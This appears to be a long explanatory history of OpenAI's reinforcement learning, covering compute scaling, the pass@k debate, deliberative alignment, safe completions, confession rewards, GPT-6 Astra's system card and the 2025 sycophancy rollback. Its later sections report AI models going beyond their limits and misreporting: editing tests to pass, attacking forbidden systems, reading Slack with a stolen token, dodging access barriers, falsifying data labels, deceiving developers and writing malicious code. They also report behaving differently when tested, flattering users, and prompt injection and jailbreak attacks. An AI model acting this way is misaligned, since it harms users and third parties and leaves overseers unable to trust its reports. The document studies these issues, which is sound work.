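When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it wrote that it had increased training compute by "an additional order of magnitude" and that more reinforcement learning kept improving performance, as more pretraining had for earlier GPT models (OpenAI, 2025). Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, interpreted this as a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3 and o4-mini* reported a broader claim from OpenAI researchers, that the new models had over 10 times the training compute of previous versions.

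The two readings differ greatly. If o1's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, increasing it tenfold would raise total compute by only 9%. The narrower reading is more likely, because OpenAI made the statement in a passage about reinforcement learning.

OpenAI has given no figures for the scale of reinforcement learning in its models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed one of OpenAI's investigations in May 2026, explained in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that this information is commercially sensitive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks for safety reasons, and that its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold.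 OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets" on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

### Outside estimates

The most careful estimate for GPT-5 comes from *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It estimates that most language models before September 2024 had about 100 times as much pretraining as post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training matches an older one with $200 million and $2 million. Post-training's share of the total rises from 1% to 9%, although spending on it stays the same.

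Epoch concluded that OpenAI had scaled up post-training on a smaller model, so GPT-5 probably used less total training compute than GPT-4.5. It also cited an estimate that compute for reasoning training could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months, so Epoch expected the growth to slow within about a year.

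SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* went further, claiming that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o's base model. If so, OpenAI's gains over those 18 months came from post-training alone. The claim comes from an industry newsletter, not from OpenAI. It cannot apply to GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI stated in its training summary that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model.

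For GPT-5.4 Thinking, Redwood Research guessed in a footnote that the reinforcement learning might have involved ten trillion tokens. The guess is easier to grasp beside two runs with published details:

| Model | Tokens in reinforcement learning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | At most about 0.5 billion | Published number of answers and length limit |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | About 50 billion | Published number of rollouts, assuming 10,000 tokens each |
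| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Perhaps 10,000 billion | Redwood's guess |

For R1-Zero, Khatri and colleagues put reinforcement learning at 3.75% of pretraining compute.

Reinforcement learning's share of compute also differs from its share of cost. Much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating rollouts, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints, each operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, so a developer that uses 20% of its operations for reinforcement learning spends a third of its budget there.

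### Curves with a ceiling

Developers who spend this much want to know in advance what they will get for it. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question. They found that the pass rate R on mathematics problems follows an S-shaped curve as the compute C increases:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which training has achieved half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With the invented values R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.60, B = 2 and C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours, the curve runs as follows:

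| GPU-hours | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.36 |
| 4,000 | 0.45 |
| 8,000 | 0.54 |
| 16,000 | 0.58 |
| 100,000 | 0.60 |

The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the second half.

Different training methods had different ceilings, and some that looked better early on fell behind later. Larger batches and longer chains of thought slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision also raised it, from 0.52 to 0.61. The precision matters because the program that generates rollouts and the program that updates the policy calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio in the clipped objective that GRPO shares with PPO. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much reinforcement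 learning compute.

These ceilings apply to a fixed model and dataset, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most research budgets allow. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as a curve with a ceiling. Predictions from both formulas were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning.

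Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, calculated from OpenAI's graphs that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times as much compute to bring the same gain as 100 times as much thinking at the time of use. A tenfold increase in training is then worth only about a threefold increase in thinking. Ord argued that such increases in training were possible only because reinforcement learning started from a very low base, and that they would soon become impractical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replied that the data are thin and that training has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. The point about efficiency is plausible, given how much Khatri and colleagues gained from a change in numerical precision.

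### Pass@k

A model's pass rate can rise because it has learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or because it solves the same problems more reliably. To distinguish between the two, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. If reinforcement learning raises the 2% to 80%, the model will score much higher on an ordinary benchmark, even though the base model could already find the solution.

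In practice, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 5 correct attempts out of 256, pass@16 is 27.8%.

Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 50% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time but never uses the approach that the second requires.

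| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 48% |
| 4 | 51% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

### The case that reinforcement learning only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported that open models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but that the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

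The researchers also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. On two AIME problems, these answers resembled the ones the base model was already most likely to write. Distillation, in which a small model imitates a stronger model's reasoning, instead raised the score at every number of attempts. This result serves as a control, showing that pass@k can detect when training widens a model's range of abilities.

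The results with 256 attempts are less one-sided than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection, Omni-MATH, and on 500 problems from MATH:

| Training | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
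| 150 updates | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 updates | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 updates | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 updates, the trained model had lost almost nothing on one test and gained a point on the other. When the researchers compared six algorithms, three slightly beat the base model on Omni-MATH at 256 attempts and all six did on MATH. The clear losses came with longer training, but at 128 problems per update, 450 updates go through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. Between updates 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems and by only 3 on new ones. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from repeating a small dataset.

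A second weakness is that a model can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes on the hardest AIME problems, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. But one of the two solutions they printed as correct is doubtful. In a problem about how many residents of a town own four particular items, the base model used a sound method but wrote a total of 2,024 as 1,924 and a subtraction of 905 as 805. The two errors happened to cancel, giving the right answer, 73. Guessing is not a problem for the programming results, since a guess would almost never pass a full set of tests.

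Later small-scale experiments support the sharpening view. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after 200 steps of training. The trained model scored 2.1 points higher with a single attempt, but the base model scored higher with 64. The guide called this result "decisive", but the test had only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three points. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but these were easy problems on which it already succeeded 23.5% of the time on average.

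Karan and Du came close to GRPO's results on 500 MATH problems without further training of the base model, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). They sampled from the model in a way that favours whole answers to which it already gives a high probability. On those problems at least, much of what reinforcement learning achieves was already available in the base model.

### The case for new abilities

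The best-known evidence on the other side is ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. Khatri and colleagues say it uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. The project used 16,000 GPU-hours and several measures to keep the outputs varied, including a KL penalty and policy resets. The value of the KL penalty may depend on the rest of the method, because pass@128 fell sharply when Yue and colleagues added a weak one to their own training. ProRL differed from their experiments in length, variety of tasks and method, so it is unclear which of these contributed to its success.

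Longer training alone can make some difference. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, most of the early improvement came from learning the required answer format. Another 2,000 training steps after progress had apparently stopped raised accuracy, ignoring formatting, from 30.0% to 40.8%. The researchers considered this a real gain in reasoning, but a higher score on single attempts does not prove that the model can solve new problems.

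*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tested whether the starting point matters. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, though 32 attempts is a weaker test of new ability than 256. The researchers suggested that sharpening occurs when supervised fine-tuning has already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving little for reinforcement learning to discover. This cannot fully explain the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, who also started from base models, though those models may have seen similar solutions in pretraining.

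*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows, provided the reward is correct and dense, meaning that it also credits partial progress. If a solution needs five unfamiliar steps, each with a 10% chance, a model rewarded only for the final answer would receive a reward about once in 100,000 attempts, but a model rewarded for each step would receive one for the first step about once in ten. Training for the 2017 backflip also rewarded partial progress, because people could prefer a clip that was only slightly closer to a flip.

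### Rare successes and the size of the run

Reinforcement learning cannot reward an answer that never appears in its rollouts. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) used this limit to predict when GRPO will spread a new behaviour. In a simplified setting, it found that the result depends on how many groups of attempts are likely to contain a success that uses the behaviour. When that number is near the threshold for spreading, chance decides whether the behaviour spreads, so a single experiment can mislead in either direction. Successes on different problems also add up if they rely on the same skill.

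If this holds for real language models, which the researchers could not yet test, the size of the run matters a great deal. Take an approach that would help with every training problem but that the base model uses successfully once in 100,000 attempts:

| Training run | Rollouts | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, 150 updates | About 150,000 | 1.5 |
| R1-Zero | About 5.3 million | 53 |
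| GPT-5.4 Thinking, at 10 trillion tokens and 10,000 tokens per rollout | 1 billion | 10,000 |

In the smallest run, the model would probably not find the approach or would fail to learn it, while in the largest it would have many chances to find and learn it. This is a strong reason not to assume that results from small open models apply to GPT models.

It also shows that "new" is ambiguous. The base model has a 0.3% chance of using the approach successfully in 256 attempts, so if training made the approach common, pass@256 would count it as a new ability. Measured over a few hundred thousand attempts, the same change would count as sharpening. Yue and colleagues acknowledged that even random tokens would produce a correct solution in an astronomical number of tries, and argued that a few hundred or a thousand attempts is a realistic limit. That limit is reasonable for a user, but a large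 training run can make far more attempts.

### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Yue and colleagues tested models on problems with known answers, but OpenAI's models have since produced new mathematical results. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra helped prove a bound of 186. It also improved a term, unchanged for more than 80 years, in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes.

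These results rule out the crudest version of the sharpening view, in which a model can only repeat solutions from its training data. The version that Yue and colleagues defend remains possible, because a base model might also write a new proof once in a very large number of attempts. Greater reliability could account for much of the difference. If a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about nine times in ten. This makes the stronger model useful to a mathematician, even though the weaker one could usually do each step.

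A direct test would give Astra's base model the same problems and the same number of attempts. OpenAI did not publish one, and the result would be hard to interpret because OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write some of Astra's training data. If any of that data went into pretraining, a skill that an earlier model learned through reinforcement learning would look in Astra as if it came from pretraining.

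## 2024–2026: Training safety rules by reward, from o1 to GPT-6

When OpenAI first trained models with written safety rules, it gave the rules only to the grader, and the model had to infer them from its scores. The o-series models reason in writing before they answer, so OpenAI could teach them the rules directly and train them to apply them to each request. It did this with o1 and o3, then for GPT-5 changed what the reward measures. By GPT-6, it was also training models against an automated attacker and penalising cheating.

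### Deliberative alignment

In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company gave two reasons why safety-trained models still fell for trick prompts and refused harmless ones. The models had to respond at once, even to difficult requests, and they had to work out OpenAI's standards from large sets of labelled examples. The new method has five steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
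2. For each safety-related prompt, a program adds the relevant policy and tells the model to consult it. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then an answer.
3. A second model, the judge, reads the policy and scores the results. OpenAI keeps only the ones with high scores.
4. A program deletes the policy from the prompts, and the first model learns to imitate the reasoning and answers through supervised fine-tuning.
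5. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to prompts without seeing the policy, and the judge, which does see it, supplies the reward.

No person writes any of the reasoning or answers. Rodriguez explains in *Inside Deliberative Alignment* that each prompt in step 2 comes with the detailed policy for its category, such as self-harm or extremism, and only summaries of the other policies, because the full set is very long.

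Deleting the policy text in step 4 forces the model to learn the policy. The examples come from a model that can read the policy, which produces a chain of thought c and an answer y for a prompt x with probability G(c, y | x, policy). Training then raises log π(c, y | x), which is not conditioned on the policy text. The model can give such reasoning a high probability only if it can recall the rules from memory.

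According to Rodriguez, the judge reads the chain of thought in step 3 but not in step 5. If the reward depended on the reasoning, the model could learn to write reasoning that looks compliant while giving unsafe answers. When OpenAI announced o1 three months earlier, it said it did not train the chain of thought to follow policies. Step 4 is hard to reconcile with that statement, because it trains the model to imitate reasoning that a judge has approved under the policy.

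One of OpenAI's examples is a request written in ROT13, a code that shifts each letter by 13 places. The user asked how to handle payments for a porn site without being traced by the police. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, identified the code as an attempt to trick it and went through the policy on wrongdoing. It then refused.

On two public tests, one of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and one of harmless requests, o1 combined safety and helpfulness better than GPT-4o and leading rival models. But o1 was also a stronger model than GPT-4o, so this comparison does not show how much the method contributed.

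### What each stage contributes

OpenAI also ran ablations, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. *LLMs之o3*, a Chinese commentary that reprints the paper's introduction, gives the main finding that supervised fine-tuning provides the model with "a strong prior", a good starting habit of reasoning about safety, which reinforcement learning refines.

*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) reports results for a similar method, in which a model that reads images and text learns to check its answers against a policy. Across three kinds of jailbreak, the original model responded safely 43.9% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised this to 90.2%, and reinforcement learning alone to 81.6%. On one attack, reinforcement learning alone reached 59.5%, compared with 90.5% for supervised fine-tuning alone and 97.0% for both together.

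Adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning cut unsafe responses to that attack from 9.5% to 3.0%. It is unsurprising that reinforcement learning alone was weak, since a model that has never seen an example of checking an answer against a policy will rarely do so in its rollouts. These safety rates do not measure how many harmless requests the models refused.

### Rules and the model that follows them

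In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the method worked well for teaching a model which requests to refuse, but said it would "scare the hell out of me" as OpenAI's main alignment strategy. A model that shares its designers' aims will make fewer mistakes if it consults the rules. If its aims differ, reasoning about the rules may only help it pursue its own aims while staying within the rules' wording. Mowshowitz described the process as a model judging its own outputs, and worried that it could entrench and magnify any mistakes in the initial set-up. He also noted that people had designed the test jailbreaks for models that do not reason about policies.

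*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) supports part of this concern with evidence that models trained this way can keep unsafe behaviour from their base model.

### From refusals to safe completions

Deliberative alignment still rewarded o3 for deciding correctly whether to refuse. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) showed that this decision could depend on how a request was worded. o3 answered in full when a prompt asked in neutral technical language for the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but it refused when another prompt asked for the same details more bluntly.

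The request is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A fireworks crew might need the details, but so might someone building a bomb. It is hard to tell from the wording which of them is asking, so OpenAI began to judge the answer instead of the request.

The supervised stage stayed much the same, except that the model now learned to choose between three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational details, or a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. The larger change was in reinforcement learning, where two reward models read the prompt and the final answer. One gives a score s from 0 to 1 for safety under the policy, and the other gives a score h from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. The reward is their product:

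r = h × s

An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. With invented scores, four answers to the pyrotechnics request compare as follows:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with safety standards and an offer of further help | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
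| General explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from making up for a severe violation. When Mu and colleagues added rule-based rewards to a preference score in 2024, they had to fit the weights carefully to achieve this. But a minor violation can still raise the product if it makes the answer helpful enough, as the last row shows. How often that happens depends on how low the safety model scores borderline answers.

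GPT-5's actual response resembled the third row. The model declined to give specifications and referred the user to fire-safety standards, licensed technicians and manufacturers' data. It also offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. Models had been told to refuse anything too close to advice or instructions for wrongdoing, but they are now supposed to judge whether an answer would make harm materially easier. A model may describe car thieves' best-known methods in broad terms, but it should refuse to give even general information to a user who says they want to blow up a building.

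### Tests of safe completions

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. The controlled one used two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. The models answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

In the controlled comparison, the new training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same for clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale of 1 to 4. Part of this gain follows from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety information 2 and concrete alternatives 3. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

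Outside reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour:

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers to these prompts. But in the controlled comparison, the new training made answers on this topic more helpful without making them safer, so the lower rate may come from other differences between the models.

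### A separate reward for confessing

All these rewards depend on a judge that may miss something. In December 2025, OpenAI published an experiment with "confessions", in which a model answers a request and then reports whether it followed its instructions. A judge scores this report only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer.

The separation matters when a model has already fooled the first grader. Suppose a model edits a test so that its faulty program passes, and earns a reward of 1:

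| Report | Total if the report can lower the answer's reward | Total with separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Admits editing the test | 0 | 1 for the answer + 1 for honesty = 2 |
| Denies it | 1 | 1 for the answer + 0 for honesty = 1 |

Separate rewards make training favour admitting the trick, whereas under one shared reward the model would lose a point for admitting it and training would favour denial. The model keeps its reward for cheating, so the method makes cheating easier to find without discouraging it. It also requires a judge that can recognise an honest report, and it cannot expose an error the model does not detect. In September 2026 OpenAI named confessions as one possible way to monitor future models, alongside reading their reasoning and examining their internal activity.

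### An almost unchanged paragraph

OpenAI's system cards include a standard paragraph about reasoning training. In the o1 card, it says that training teaches the models to improve their reasoning, try several approaches and "recognize their mistakes", and that reasoning helps them follow OpenAI's policies and resist attempts to bypass safety rules. The wording has changed only slightly in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

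OpenAI greatly increased its use of reinforcement learning over the same period. The paragraph mentions that OpenAI used the method but omits the tasks, how OpenAI scored the rollouts and how long the training ran.

### Training GPT-6 Astra to follow rules

OpenAI disclosed somewhat more elsewhere in the Astra card. It reported alignment work at every stage, from choosing pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning, and described three parts of this work.

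The first part uses the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. Astra trained on a large and varied set of examples that apply the Spec's principles to real situations. Other examples taught it to use common sense when acting as an agent and how to respond to signs of mental health problems. OpenAI did not specify which examples the model learned from by imitation and which by reward.

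OpenAI used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, for adversarial training. One of its attacks is prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Astra learns to ignore these instructions and still finish the user's task. On OpenAI's own prompt-injection test, the success rate of the defence rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. In a separate jailbreak test, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

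Results on an outside benchmark were good but less impressive. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. That chance was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards enabled and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions whenever they came up in other training tasks. To test whether this carried over to new situations, it gave models some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and, as a shortcut, put a second copy of the answer on a system that was not part of the task. It built the test after a security incident in July 2026 that involved problems from the same benchmark. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately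 in 1.3% of attempts.

In other research, OpenAI found that training beneficial behaviour in one domain improved alignment in unrelated ones. This makes it more plausible that the penalties had a broad effect. However, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol also differ in their pretraining data and capabilities, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Warnings, barriers and simulated office work

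OpenAI published several other comparisons in the card:

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Worked around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get past a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

In the first test, the model meets a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, and should respect it. OpenAI wrote this test and the second one after Astra's training had ended, so Astra could not have been trained on them. Astra looked for a way round the barrier in nearly one run in five. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the outer safeguards that would probably have stopped some of the attempts.

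The office test included unauthorised purchases and data leaks. Giving the models a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so it evidently behaved almost as carefully without the policy.

### Thirty-four flags against 73

OpenAI's largest test replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Each model received the same earlier conversation and produced the next turn, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitoring model then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission.

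Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received a flag at level 4. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it, without permission, to read Slack messages.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the flags were independent, the true reduction would probably lie between 30% and 70%. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

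OpenAI's measure of misbehaviour is a greater problem. The monitor relied on the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI found elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning tends to be shorter and contain less incriminating evidence. The monitor could therefore have missed some misbehaviour, which would account for part of the apparent improvement. OpenAI also cautioned that its employees' tasks differ from customers' tasks.

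In 9.6% of the replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it knew it was being tested, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested may behave differently in real use. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but OpenAI could only exclude tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion.

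Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that finding no failures in its tests does not show that Astra is reliable in other settings. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argued that several of the card's claims about Astra's alignment and the limits of its abilities were unjustified.

### What the outside testers found

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's outputs expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for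 or against Astra's alignment.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects that had nothing to do with the challenge. It invented identities to deceive the developers, made legitimate contributions to win their trust before attacking, and wrote malicious code. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly.

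These results limit what one can conclude from OpenAI's planted-shortcut test, in which Astra had a perfect record on a similar task. Astra often considered in its reasoning whether an action was within the challenge's scope, then took it anyway. It frequently asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outside projects only when it has correctly recognised them as fake, the result is much less worrying. The institute could not yet tell whether this was so. It noted that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

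## 2025–2026: Flattery and goblin metaphors, two habits learned from faulty rewards

Rewards can teach a model unwanted habits. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. From late 2025, several GPT-5 models kept putting goblins into their metaphors. OpenAI traced both habits largely to its rewards, and its accounts include details of product training that it had rarely published since GPT-4.

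### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI called the new version sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

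In its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025), a software blogger, called this post "relatively thin" but likened the longer one of 2 May to a good postmortem of a service outage.

### How several rewards combine

The second post gives a rare description of how OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT. After supervised fine-tuning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and several reward signals rate them. The signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. OpenAI wrote that the model's final behaviour depends on which signals the company chooses and how it weights them.

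The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI did not publish the weights or the formula, but a weighted sum is the simplest way to combine two signals:

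R = (1 − w) × P + w × T

Here P is the main reward, T is the predicted approval of users and w is the weight on their approval. Suppose a user plans to quit a job and spend all their savings on opening a candle shop. A frank answer points out that the user has no customers yet, and a flattering answer calls the plan inspired. The main reward gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Users' approval is 0.6 for the frank answer and 0.8 for the flattering one, or 0.95 if memory lets the model tailor its praise to the user. These numbers are invented, and w is 0.4 when the thumbs reward is in use:

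| Training | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| With memory | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| With the thumbs reward | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| With both | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The two changes together put the flattering answer ahead, but neither does so alone, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. Without memory, the flattering answer would come out ahead only if w rose above 0.5.

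Reinforcement learning can turn small differences in reward like these into large changes in behaviour. With InstructGPT's KL coefficient of 0.02, the best possible policy under the main reward alone multiplies the odds of the frank answer over the flattering one by about 22,000. With both changes, it instead multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the frank one by 2.7.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results from retraining the model without the thumbs reward. It is also unclear how new this use of the ratings was. The first post describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of teaching models, while the second calls the reward in this update "additional". OpenAI may have used the ratings differently before.

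### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI checked the update with automatic tests, safety evaluations, trials by its own experts and an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new model. The automatic tests looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some experts felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

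The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had supplied the new reward. A model that has learned to earn approval by flattery will also do well on a test that counts approval, a weakness OpenAI only partly acknowledged. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 against evaluating a model with the same labellers whose choices had trained it.

OpenAI's required pre-launch tests did not measure sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and the company's researchers had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI promised to add such tests and to consider blocking a launch over personality, deception and similar problems, even when A/B results were good. It also planned to add a trial phase for volunteers and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not commit in either post to stop using thumbs data as a reward.

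### A reward against flattery

Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require larger changes to how companies train models. OpenAI made one such change for GPT-5. The company scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations typical of real use and used the score as a reward signal in training.

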